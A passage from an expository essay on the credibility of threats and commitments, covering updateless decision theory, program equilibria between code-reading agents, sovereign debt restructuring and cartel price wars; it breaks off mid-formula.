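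An updateless agent follows the policy that was best according to its prior beliefs, a policy being a complete list of what to do after each possible observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent adopts f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility before it observes anything, and then looks up what that policy prescribes. Dai's first version chose a response to one observation at a time, and he corrected this in 2010. The correction matters for threats because the value of punishing after one history depends on what the agent would do after the others.

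Updateless agents still use evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white ones. The best policy is to base each prediction on the balls that remain, as an ordinary statistician would.

### Would updateless agents renegotiate?

Dai's post does not discuss renegotiation, but the definition can be applied to Ray's two-period game, where matching on A, B or C pays each player 4, 3 or 1. Without discounting, a player whose policy is to punish a first-period deviation with C can expect 4 + 3 = 7. A player who would forgive it can expect only 3 + 3 = 6, because the other player has no reason to choose A in the first period. After a deviation, however, forgiving is worth 3 and punishing is worth 1. An updateless player will refuse to forgive, provided that four premises hold:

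1. The player compares whole policies from before the first period, when the comparison is between 7 and 6.
2. The other player can tell whether this player would forgive.
3. This player takes into account that the other's first move depends on the answer.
4. If this player refuses to forgive, the other will go along with the punishment.

The fourth premise is easy to satisfy because C is the best response to C. An updateless player who blocks renegotiation is therefore doing something less drastic than Gauthier's retaliating country. Punishing is already in the player's interest, given what the other player will do, so the player only has to turn down an offer that would benefit both.

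An updateless player would still accept some offers. An injured player who thinks only about the future may accept, in place of repentance, a fine slightly too small to deter defection. In the running game at δ = 0.9, an updateless player would refuse any fine below the 1.11 needed for deterrence, but has no reason to insist on repentance if the offender pays that much.

Some philosophers would reject the first premise. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz criticises a closely related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He considers a person who can see the contents of two boxes and may take one or both. A predictor has put a million dollars in one box only if it expects the person to leave the $1,000 in the other. People who take one box usually end up much richer, but Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both because, whatever the boxes contain, doing so yields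 $1,000 more. By the same reasoning, it would not be rational to refuse forgiveness after an offence just because players who never forgive do better.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests keeping the recommendations but explaining them differently. An agent who pays the predictor is cooperating with their past self, which is a consideration separate from decision theory. This reduces the disagreement with Schwarz, but it doesn't give someone who feels no loyalty to their past self a reason to punish.

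### When cooperation can look like defection

Errors make a harsh policy costly even if it deters every deliberate offence. Suppose that in each period of the running game there is a 5% chance that one player's cooperation looks like defection to both players, while real defections are always visible. Let δ be 0.9. Under grim trigger, cooperation survives each period with probability 0.95, so its value V satisfies

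V = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V,

which gives V = 0.2/0.145, or about 1.38. Without errors it would be 2. Grim trigger still deters defection, which would yield an average of only 0.3, and it is much better than never punishing, which leads to mutual defection and a payoff of 0.

The players know that nobody defects deliberately in this equilibrium, so they can infer that every apparent defection is an error, which is a strong reason to forgive it. But if they always forgave, a player could defect deliberately and claim it was an error, and the threat of punishment would no longer deter defection. An updateless player would therefore punish even when sure that the other player is innocent.

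Such a player would also look for a less costly threat. Suppose an apparent offender has to repent for one period, and repeats this if the repentance also looks like defection. In any later period there is then a 5% chance that one of the players is repenting. They average 1 each in such a period instead of 2, so if errors are equally likely to affect either player, the policy is worth

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1) = 1.955.

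The players can do slightly better by using a public random draw to demand repentance after only 40% of apparent defections.

| Policy | Average payoff from following it | Average payoff from defecting deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| Never punish | 0, since both defect | Not applicable |
| Grim trigger | 1.38 | 0.3 |
| One period of repentance | 1.955 | About 1.8 |
| Repentance 40% of the time | 1.982 | Just under 1.982 |

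An agent choosing in advance would thus keep a threat but make it only slightly harsher than necessary. Repentance also survives ordinary renegotiation, so being updateless brings no advantage here. It would help in the market where two firms choose quantities. At δ = 0.3, updateless firms could share the monopoly profit by threatening the one-period price collapse. Firms that renegotiate would skip that punishment, and keeping the offender out of the market for a period instead would not deter cheating at that δ.

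### Recognising the policy

A threat deters only players who know about it. A comment under Dai's post describes two people who each design an AI to play a single prisoner's dilemma against the other's AI, with both programs hidden. If the designers would defect themselves, they should apparently make their AIs defect too, since neither program can respond to the other's code. Similarly, an agent gains nothing from being unforgiving if its partner can't tell whether it would forgive.

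Repetition helps only partly, because players can observe each other's past actions, but a threat that always works never produces evidence that the player would carry it out. A player who has never faced an offence may be unforgiving or just lucky. In the noisy game, players occasionally see punishments, so errors make the policy easier to recognise, although they also lower its payoff.

### Dependence on the prior

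Suppose a player in Ray's two-period game thinks there is a probability r that the other player will believe the threat. A player who doesn't believe it will deviate, and then go along with the punishment on finding that the threat was serious. The unforgiving policy is then worth 7 with probability r and 0 + 1 = 1 otherwise. Playing B in both periods is worth 6 for certain. The threat is therefore worthwhile only if

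7r + (1 − r) > 6, that is, if r > 5/6.

An updateless player with a prior of 0.9 adopts the threat, and one with a prior of 0.8 doesn't. If the other player then deviates, the player with a prior of 0.9 knows that the threat has failed. They still carry it out, which lowers their payoff by 2, for the sake of the cases in which it would have worked. How convincing this is depends on why the player should still act on the prior. It might be a careful estimate, but it might also be a guess that the player would now reject, and updateless decision theory doesn't specify which prior to use.

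### Incompatible commitments

A player who can commit to a threat can also use it to demand a larger share. In the running game, player 1 could insist on an arrangement worth 2.5 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2, and threaten permanent defection otherwise. If player 2 expects this and has made no commitment, accepting is better than getting 0. But player 2 can make the same demand, and no feasible arrangement gives both of them 2.5. The choice of policy then becomes a game of its own:

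| | Player 2 accepts any offer | Player 2 demands 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts any offer** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **Player 1 demands 2.5** | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player makes the demand with probability 1/2. They both carry out their threats a quarter of the time, and each gets 1.25 on average, although both could have gotten 2.

If each player will give way to a commitment they see the other make, each wants to commit first. They therefore race to make demands before they know enough about each other to tell whether the demands will clash. An updateless player may refuse to give way to an earlier commitment, because a policy of giving way would invite such demands. Refusing removes the advantage of committing first if the other player can foresee the refusal. If both players have already committed, refusing leaves each with 0.

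Players who agreed on what was fair would avoid the clash by committing only to a fair division. In the running game, 2 each is an obvious choice. But two firms with different costs might disagree about whether to divide the market or the profits equally, and each could resolutely defend its own answer.

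## Whether repetition can replace one-shot commitment

A player can make a threat or promise believable in two main ways. They can bind themselves before a single encounter so that they cannot back out, or they can meet the other player again and have something to lose. Binding requires no future encounters, and in theory it can achieve almost everything that repetition can.

### Programs that read each other

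Suppose that the players in the running prisoner's dilemma meet only once, and each submits a computer program to play for them. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace this idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, developed it formally, using a program that works as follows:

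1. Compare the other program's text with this one.
2. If they are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 0. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. It works much like grim trigger, but the program responds to the other program's text rather than its action, so the punishment comes at the same moment as the offence and the discount factor doesn't matter.

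The programs can also sustain unequal bargains. For example, the shared text can have player 1's program defect with probability 1/2 and player 2's cooperate, which gives them 2.5 and 0.5 on average. If one player submits a different text, the other's program holds that player to the minmax payoff. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any payoffs that give each player at least the minmax, if the players can reach those payoffs by randomising independently.

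A player who is bound to punish also needs no reward for doing so. In Ozdaglar's game, where player 2 gets −100 from punishing player 1, a pair of programs can sustain a payoff of 6 each in a single encounter. Mutual minmaxing required a δ of at least 0.953, or an average of about 21 encounters. But if player 1 submits the wrong program text by mistake, player 2 loses 100.

Such mistakes are easy to make because a single extra space makes two program texts differ. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason, and prefer programs that respond to what the other program does.

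*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a fixed length limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit this program if the proof system proves only true statements. Earlier work by Critch and colleagues shows that two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof about the other.

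The program in Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. Two copies simulate each other until one simulation happens to stop at "cooperate", so both cooperate. Oesterheld compares this program to tit-for-tat, and in the running game the two have the same threshold. If the other program cooperates with probability c, its owner gets

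3[ε + (1 − ε)c] − c,

which rises with c as long as 1 − ε is above 1/3. The probability of running the simulation thus takes the place of δ. Tit-for-tat usually fails as a credible threat because an injured player would rather let the offence pass, but a program can't change its mind.

### Lawyers, advertisements and contracts

Commitments of this kind don't require computers. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can go without a lawyer, hire a tough one, who always defects, or hire a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, their lawyers cooperate.

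But conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the other player's commitment rather than to the resulting action. Each advertisement must then specify a definite price for every advertisement the other shop could place.

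They also extend Tennenholtz's result to payoffs that require players to coordinate their randomising. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. If they randomise independently, their best equal payoff is 3.125 each, which they get when each fights with probability 5/8. In a repeated game, they could average about 5 each by taking turns to fight.

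In a single encounter, the players can get 5 each by holding a joint lottery. Each names a plan and submits a random number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the players' commitment devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to decide who fights. Neither player can bias this lottery as long as the other's number is random. If the plans differ, each player's device minmaxes the other player. With such devices, two players can reach every feasible payoff pair at or above the minmax, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that players "do not have to resort to repetition" to cooperate.

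This leaves many possible agreements, and a contract binds the players only if both sign the same one. Talking beforehand helps them choose one. Players who rely on repetition can also choose an agreement this way, but they can talk again later and call off a punishment.

### When the other side is hard to read

Commitments deter only if the other player can see them. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive incomplete information about each other, such as AI agents that know only that they come from the same company or model family. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs with more information could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium. More information also increased cooperation in a simulated evolutionary process in which more successful programs became more common.

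A simple case in the running game shows why. Suppose each program can read the other with probability t and cooperates when it can't read the other. A player who submits a program that always defects gains 1, but with probability t loses the other's cooperation, which is worth 3. Cooperation is therefore possible if t is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for δ.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate readers of code, so that agents would not need formal proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave such models 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names and comments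 were hidden, and 84% when all the names in the code were scrambled. Models made more mistakes with programs that randomised.

In the running game, an error rate of 12% would still leave a strong incentive to cooperate. If each player's program cooperates whenever it judges the other to be cooperative, each player gets 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 on average. A player who always defects gets 0.12 × 3 = 0.36. The incentive disappears at an error rate of 40%. However, these programs were not written to deceive a reader, and a player who wants to defect could write a deceptive one.

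### What repetition needs instead

Players who can't commit themselves in advance can rely on repetition instead if they are patient enough, can see what others did, can't escape their record, and won't agree to cancel the punishment.

In *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013) prefer to interpret δ for artificial agents as the probability that the game continues. They doubt that machines should value the future as people do, but any machine can break down. Under this interpretation, two agents in the running game can't sustain cooperation if they meet fewer than 1.5 times on average, or if they know exactly when their deployment will end.

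Imperfect observation raises the patience required. Suppose both players learn of a defection only with probability m, and otherwise carry on cooperating. Grim trigger then deters defection if

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + 2δ(1 − m), that is, if δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2m).

The threshold is 1/3 if they notice every defection, 1/2 if they notice half, and 0.83 if they notice one in ten.

The same formula applies if players see every defection but an offender can return under a new name with probability 1 − m. If offenders can always do so, m is 0 and no amount of patience is enough to deter defection. Established players could respond by making every newcomer repent for one period, as if the newcomer had just defected. Changing names would then bring no advantage, and the threshold would return to 1/3, but an honest newcomer would get −1 in the first period instead of 2.

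Players also need to remember offences. Burkov and Chaib-draa emphasise that artificial agents have limited memory and must use strategies with a finite description. Grim trigger fits these limits easily, because it only needs to record whether anyone has ever defected. But an agent whose memory is erased after every encounter cannot keep even this record, so its partner can defect without being punished later. Tennenholtz's program works without memory of past encounters, because it needs only the other program's current text.

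Finally, renegotiation can rule out the punishments that require the least patience. For the two firms choosing quantities, replacing the one-period price collapse with a punishment they would not agree to skip raised the required δ from 1/8 to 1/2. If such binding contracts were legal, the firms could commit to a price collapse as punishment even in a single encounter, whatever their δ.

### One lasting player and many passing ones

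Sometimes only one side plays repeatedly, as when a shop's customers never return. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies one long-lived player who faces a series of opponents. Each opponent plays once but knows what happened before. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, every opponent defects because nobody can punish them later, so the long-lived player defects too, however patient.

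Having the short-lived player move first can solve this problem. The long-lived player can then punish a defection immediately, so the short-lived player gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The long-lived player cooperates to keep the trust of future opponents, and in the running game this again requires a δ of at least 1/3.

In other games, the long-lived player can sustain some cooperation but gets less than they could by binding themselves. Fudenberg and colleagues use this example, in which player 1 is long-lived:

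| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: D** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: U** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |

Player 2 is willing to choose L only if player 1 chooses D at least half the time, but not almost always. If player 1 could commit to choosing between U and D by tossing a fair coin, player 2 could respond with L, and player 1 would get an average payoff of 3.

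Without this commitment, if later opponents see only player 1's actions, player 1 can never get more than 2. Let v be player 1's highest equilibrium payoff. If player 2 never chooses L in the first period, player 1 gets at most 1 in that period. If player 2 does sometimes choose L, player 1 must sometimes choose D, which pays at most 2. Since player 1 can expect at most v from the next period on,

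v ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δv,

which gives v ≤ 2 for every δ below 1. The difficulty is that U pays 2 more than D when player 2 chooses L. Player 1 will randomise only if choosing U leads to worse treatment later. Opponents must therefore punish player 1 regularly for choosing U, even though the strategy requires it half the time.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that a sufficiently patient player 1 can get 3 if opponents can inspect the coin toss afterwards. Reputation can also help. According to Fudenberg and David Levine, player 1's expected payoff approaches 3 as δ approaches 1 if opponents initially think there is some chance that player 1 is a type who always randomises equally between U and D. Repetition can then replace commitment almost completely, but only because opponents are unsure what kind of player they face.

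### Renegotiation inside a program

Players who can bind themselves may make incompatible commitments, as when both demand 2.5 in the running game. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask whether programs could resolve such conflicts before anyone acts.

In one example, two people use AI assistants to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 gives them payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives each of them 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0. Each person may think the other is likely to give way and so submit a program that always chooses their own favourite slot, in which case both get 0.

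DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation routine to each player's original program, which becomes the default:

1. Check whether the other program also has a renegotiation routine.
2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is inefficient and both routines propose the same improvement, carry out the improvement.
4. Otherwise, follow the default program.

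If both routines replace a clash with slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0. A player might still refuse to include the routine for fear of looking weak. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, when the programs don't renegotiate, the other program treats a program with the routine exactly as it would treat the default alone. The routine then changes the outcome only when the change is an improvement, so including it never leaves a player worse off.

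The players may still disagree about which improvement to choose. In a more flexible version, each program therefore lists every outcome it would accept, and the lists may overlap. A shared rule then selects an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on. Each list can depend on the other program, so a player can offer a modest compromise to an opponent who would otherwise agree to nothing, but not to an opponent who would accept something better for the player.

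DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players are willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee each of them the lowest payoff they get in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, this is 1. The proof requires three conditions:

- Other programs do not punish a program for having the routine.
- If a player also offers outcomes that raise the other's payoff no further than this guaranteed minimum, the other player does not withdraw any offers in response.
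- Adding outcomes that are at least as good for both players never makes the shared rule choose something worse for either.

The second condition protects a player's bargaining position and explains why the guarantee is no higher than 1. If a clash leads to slot 3, a player who expects the other to insist on their favourite slot gets 1 whether they insist too or give way. If a clash instead led to a compromise worth 1.5 each, a player who would otherwise have given way would insist, because 1.5 is more than the 1 they would get by giving way. The player who offered the compromise would then get 1.5 instead of 3.

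Slot 3 still makes insisting safe, so both players may insist and get only 1 each. This is slightly more than the 0.75 each would get in the symmetric equilibrium without the routine, but a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each an average of 2. The guarantee also assumes that programs can read each other's code exactly. The guarantee is worthless in the running prisoner's dilemma because one efficient outcome gives a lone cooperator −1, less than the 0 from mutual defection.

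## Sovereign debt and the threat to stop lending

A government that borrows abroad has few ways to commit itself to repaying. Courts can seize a bankrupt company's assets for its creditors, but they can seize little from a country. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (1989), Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff put the assets that creditors could reach at a small fraction of what the debtor countries of the 1980s owed. Most of these governments could have paid over time. Of the major Latin American debtors, only Chile owed as much as a year's national product. Repayment therefore depends on what a government expects to happen if it doesn't pay, and after a default both sides may gain from a new deal. This makes sovereign debt a natural test of whether threats remain credible when the parties can renegotiate.

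### Permanent exclusion

Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz argued in 1981 that governments repay in order to keep their access to credit, which lets them borrow in bad years and repay in good ones. As Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, describe the model, a country that defaults never gets another loan. A country with income y that owes R therefore repays if

u(y) − u(y − R) ≤ expected discounted value of future access to credit.

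The left-hand side is the utility the country gains today by keeping the money. The right-hand side is the total utility the country gains in later periods from having access to credit instead of living on its own income.

Suppose a country's income is 9 in good years and 1 in bad years, each equally likely, and it values consumption of c at √c. On its own, it gets an average payoff of 2. Now suppose a creditor pays it 3.5 in every bad year and receives 4.5 in every good one. The country can then consume 4.5 every year, which is worth about 2.12, and the creditor earns 0.5 a year on average. If the country defaults in a good year, it gets 3 today and an average of 2 from then on. It therefore repays if

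√4.5 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + 2δ, that is, if δ is at least about 0.88.

The threat to stop lending is a form of grim trigger and has the same weakness. After a default, both sides would gain by resuming the old arrangement.

### Defaulting and buying insurance

*Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) gives another argument against the exclusion theory. Even if nobody ever lends to a defaulting country again, the country still has the money it didn't repay and can use it to protect itself against bad years.

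In the example at δ = 0.9, suppose the country defaults in a good year and buys insurance abroad. A premium of 2.86 buys a payment of 6.36 if the next year is bad and nothing if it is good. This is a fair price, since 0.9 × 1/2 × 6.36 = 2.86. In a bad year, the country spends 2.86 of the payment on renewing the policy and still consumes 4.5, as it did before defaulting. In a good year, it renews the policy from its income and consumes 6.14 instead of 4.5, so it is better off than if it had repaid. The insurer doesn't have to trust the country, because the country always pays in advance. Greater patience doesn't make repaying better than defaulting, because the premium stays below 3.5 at every δ below 1.

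Lenders who foresee this will not lend. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that loans to small countries depend on direct sanctions and that a reputation for repayment cannot support them.

Cole and Kehoe (1997) reply in *Models of Sovereign Debt* that this argument confines a government's reputation to its dealings with lenders. If a default also makes others distrust the government, the prospect of the resulting losses can support large debts.

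### A punishment that pays the creditor

Kletzer and Wright reject a different premise, that the insurer will keep its promise. An insurer that owes 6.36 would rather keep the money unless a court can make it pay or it has enough to gain from future business. In their model, neither borrowers nor lenders can commit themselves, and there is no outside penalty like the one that supported the loans in Ray's finite example.

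Their punishment is a temporary halt to lending. The creditor pays the country nothing until it has made a payment large enough to give the creditor the whole gain from resuming the relationship. At δ = 0.9, a country that has defaulted gets no help in bad years until it pays 4.59 in the next good year. From that year on, it consumes 4.41 a year instead of 4.5. The table gives average payoffs from the start of that good year.

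| | Country | Creditor |
|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | 2.12 | 0.90 |
| Permanent exclusion | 2.10 | 0 |
| Kletzer and Wright's punishment | 2.10 | 0.99 |

The country does no better than under permanent exclusion, so the threat deters default equally well. But the creditor now does better than under the original agreement, so it will refuse to forgive the default, like the injured player in a repentance punishment. If the next year is bad, the creditor also does better by withholding its payment than by resuming the original agreement.

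A creditor who fails to pay in a bad year faces the same punishment with the roles reversed. In the example, this requires a δ of at least 0.875, slightly less than the country needs. Kletzer and Wright calculate thresholds for a country whose income varies by 4%, the average for Latin America in the 1980s. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 4, some lending is possible if δ is above 0.92, and lending can remove all fluctuations in consumption if δ is at least 0.96. With a coefficient of 3, these thresholds rise to 0.955 and 0.978, because the country gains less from steady consumption.

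The country might also turn to a second lender. Kletzer and Wright address this with a rule they call "cheat the cheater". If a second lender lends to a country that is still under punishment, the original lender offers the country a new agreement just when the country is due to repay the second lender. The new agreement starts with a smaller payment than the country owes the second lender, so the country accepts it and leaves the second lender unpaid. The second lender foresees this and doesn't lend.

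Which premise is more realistic depends on the courts. They enforce contracts against banks and insurers, which supports Bulow and Rogoff. However, as Bulow and Rogoff point out, a defaulter that deposits money abroad risks losing it to its old creditors, so lawsuits may be part of what makes exclusion costly.

### Bargaining over sanctions

Bulow and Rogoff's second argument is that creditors who can disrupt a defaulter's trade may not be able to collect as much as the disruption would cost the country. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, the two sides take turns proposing how much the country will pay to ship its current goods undisturbed, and they can reopen any agreement later. To exclude equilibria that depend on reputation, Bulow and Rogoff assume that the country eventually stops producing.

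When offers follow each other quickly, the creditors' share of export revenue is the smallest of three numbers:

(γ + ρ)/(2γ + ρ + r), (P − 1)/P and β.

The first is the outcome of unconstrained bargaining, where γ is the rate at which goods spoil in storage, ρ is the country's rate of impatience and r is the world interest rate. The second is the share of export revenue the country would lose by consuming the goods at home, where P is the value of a unit abroad relative to its value at home. The third, β, is the share it would lose by exporting without an agreement. Debt cannot be worth more than the creditors' yearly receipts divided by r.

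For example, suppose exports are worth 100 a year, γ and ρ are both 10%, the interest rate r is 5%, and P is 4. If sanctions would cost the country 10% of its export revenue, creditors get 10 a year and the debt is worth at most 200. Peruvian officials estimated the cost of evading sanctions at 10–15% of trade. If sanctions could destroy 70% of the revenue, creditors would still get only 57 a year, because the country could hold back its goods and wait for a better offer. If r rose to 8%, they would get 53, because they would be more impatient to be paid.

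In this example, the country owes 400 but creditors can make it pay only 200, so it gains nothing if they forgive a fifth of the debt. For this reason, Bulow and Rogoff expected little benefit from proposals in the 1980s to forgive 10 or 20% of the debts of countries in difficulty.

Sanctions never occur in this model because the parties always reach agreement immediately. They matter only because they would follow if talks failed, as in Miller and Watson's theory. Kletzer and Wright cite historical evidence that creditors and their governments were reluctant to interfere with defaulters' trade. This evidence counts against the theory if creditors would also have been reluctant after failed talks, but we can't tell that from cases where talks succeeded.

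### What happens to borrowers after a default

Kletzer and Wright note that most lending relationships continued after a default, through rescheduling, partial payment or new loans. If defaulters could never borrow again, there should be few second loans. Access to credit also seems to recover quickly. In *To Pay the Piper*, Catão and Mano (2015) report that studies of emerging markets in the 1990s and 2000s found average interest premiums of up to 400 basis points (4 percentage points) when countries started borrowing again, but that these virtually disappeared within two years.

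Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, argue that such studies missed much of the penalty because they treated all defaults alike. They collected data on 180 restructurings with foreign banks and bondholders in 68 countries between 1970 and 2010, and calculated the creditors' loss, or haircut, as

haircut = 1 − (present value of new debt and cash)/(present value of old debt).

The average haircut was 37%. It was 24% when the country only postponed payments and 65% when it also reduced the face value. The average loss on restructured US corporate debt was 64%, even though courts can enforce corporate debts. Sovereign creditors thus recovered a surprisingly large part of their claims, though the 37% average includes many mild reschedulings that did not solve the country's underlying debt problem.

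Cruces and Trebesch then compared bond spreads, the extra interest over US Treasury bonds, after 27 of these restructurings and in countries that had not recently restructured. When they recorded only whether a country had restructured, the effect on spreads faded after two years, as in earlier work, but the effect of haircut size lasted longer. A haircut 22 percentage points larger was associated with spreads about 150 basis points higher in the first year and 70 higher in the fourth and fifth, after allowing for fixed differences between countries and years. With further controls for debt, growth, credit ratings and politics, the gap was 112 basis points in years four and five and 161 in years six and seven.

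Larger haircuts also went with longer exclusion. After the 67 restructurings that ended a default and were not soon followed by another, countries took an average of 5.1 years (median three) to borrow again, not counting the time spent in default before the restructuring. The average was 2.3 years after haircuts below 30% and 6.1 years after larger ones. In the most cautious estimate, a haircut 30 percentage points larger halved the chance of returning to the market in any given year.

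These results are evidence against the idea that lenders simply forget, but they don't show that lenders punish, because a country in deep trouble is likely both to impose a large haircut and to be a poor risk afterwards. Cruces and Trebesch acknowledge that their controls may not capture this fully. Edwards (2015), in *Sovereign Default, Debt Restructuring, and Recovery Rates*, finds that countries hit by worse shocks tend to have larger haircuts. He reads this as support for the theory of "excusable" default, under which lenders expect to receive less when a country has been unlucky. The implicit agreement would then allow for reduced payments, and only a reduction larger than the shock justified would call for punishment.

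### Delay and holdout creditors

In Bulow and Rogoff's model, neither side has a reason to delay an agreement, but real talks often last for years. One explanation is that creditors accept new debt as part of a settlement, which is worth little while another default is likely. Both sides may therefore prefer to wait until the country recovers. According to Cruces and Trebesch, a model by Benjamin and Wright predicts that longer delays go with larger haircuts.

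Creditors may also fail to agree among themselves. Suppose a country owes 100 bondholders 1 each, can pay 60 in total and offers each 0.55. If 95 accept, the country can pay the other five in full. Every bondholder would therefore like to hold out, but if too many do, there is no deal.

Holdouts can also sue. The United States in 1976 and Britain in 1978 passed laws that made it easier to sue foreign governments over commercial debts. Julian Schumacher, Christoph Trebesch and Henrik Enderlein collected four decades of data on such lawsuits and found that they have become more common. In the best-known case, funds that had rejected Argentina's restructuring offers won a US court order that barred Argentina from paying the holders of its new bonds unless it also paid the funds. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and settled with the main holdouts in 2016.

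Collective-action clauses let a specified majority of bondholders accept a deal on behalf of all. They make renegotiation easier, which helps when a country cannot pay. But by the logic of renegotiation-proofness, they may also weaken the threat that deters a country from defaulting when it could pay. Holdouts make renegotiation harder, but they also give a government more reason to keep paying if it expects a long dispute after default. *Sovereign Bond Restructuring Revisited* (Kletzer 2006) reviews the theoretical case for changing debt contracts to improve restructuring.

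Ethiopia's recent debt restructuring shows that many parties may have to agree to a deal. Ethiopia defaulted on its only international bond, worth $1 billion, in December 2023. According to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Targets Dec. 18 Settlement to End Nearly Three-Year Eurobond Default* (2026), a deal reached in January 2026 failed because governments that had also lent to Ethiopia thought it treated bondholders too favourably. Talks collapsed again in May, when bondholders rejected a revised offer and some threatened to sue. In November, Ethiopia offered $880 million in new bonds, a 12% cut in principal, plus cash for unpaid interest. If holders of 75% of the principal approve, Ethiopia can impose the terms on the rest, so holders of slightly more than a quarter could prevent this.

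The offer also gives bondholders the right to buy up to $1 billion of a future Ethiopian bond, though Ethiopia can instead settle this right in cash for up to $90 million. They have negotiated an option to lend again rather than threatening never to do so. CNBC Africa reports in *Creditors Back Ethiopia's Plan to Restructure Eurobond Debt* (2026) that the official creditors accepted the preliminary deal but worried that this option might favour bondholders.

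A clause cannot make the parties agree on terms. Ukraine's state-owned grid company, Ukrenergo, stopped paying interest on a government-guaranteed bond in November 2024. A deal announced in April 2025 was due to close that July but did not, and revised terms a year later needed the consent of 75% of bondholders, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Україна підтвердила держгарантію за євробондами "Укренерго" для їх реструктуризації*. By October 2026 the company had completed the restructuring with 97.49% in support, according to LB.ua's *"Укренерго" заощадить близько 135 млн завдяки реструктуризації єврооблігацій* (2026).

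Creditors can also organise before talks begin. Senegal announced on 1 September 2026 that it would seek debt relief. Ten days later, its largest bondholders announced that they had formed a group and hired lawyers (White & Case, *Formation of Ad Hoc Senegal Bondholder Group*, 2026).

### Exclusion, lawsuits and damage at home

A government may also repay because a default would damage its own economy. Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi point out that sanctions are rare and exclusion is short, so recent explanations of why governments usually repay have turned to these domestic costs. Local banks, for example, often hold government bonds, so a default can leave them unable to lend. *Structuring and Restructuring Sovereign Debt* (2016) notes that Argentina's exclusion from credit markets did not seem very costly, judging by its later growth. But its output fell by more than 15% in 2001–02, partly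 because of the disruption of its banking sector.

The available evidence cannot show how much each threat deters default. A lawsuit can keep a country out of the bond market, which looks like exclusion by unforgiving lenders. A banking crisis can raise the country's borrowing costs even if no lender wants to punish it. The recession that led to the default may also have caused part of the damage at home. In addition, the data come from countries that defaulted despite the threats. Governments that kept paying may have feared lawsuits, exclusion or a banking crisis, but their repayments would look the same in each case.

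## Price wars and punishment in real cartels

If the members of a cartel can see each other's prices and outputs, a credible threat of a price war should deter cheating, so no war should ever occur. Yet many cartels have gone through periods in which prices fell sharply, stayed low for weeks or months and then recovered without any obvious change in costs. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that such wars show a cartel collapsing because its members have been secretly cutting prices. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) instead explains price wars as a way of keeping the cartel together.

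### Price wars without cheating

In Green and Porter's model, each firm knows its own output and sees the market price, but doesn't see what the others produce. Demand varies randomly, so a low price may mean that demand was weak or that somebody produced too much. The firms agree on a trigger price and behave as follows:

1. Each firm produces its cartel quota as long as the price stays at or above the trigger.
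2. If the price falls below the trigger, all firms switch to the outputs of the one-shot equilibrium for T periods.
3. They then return to their quotas, whatever happened to prices during the war.

This is Nash reversion with a time limit. Let c be a firm's expected profit in a normal period, k its expected profit in a war period, and α the probability that the price falls below the trigger when everyone keeps to the quotas. The average payoff is then

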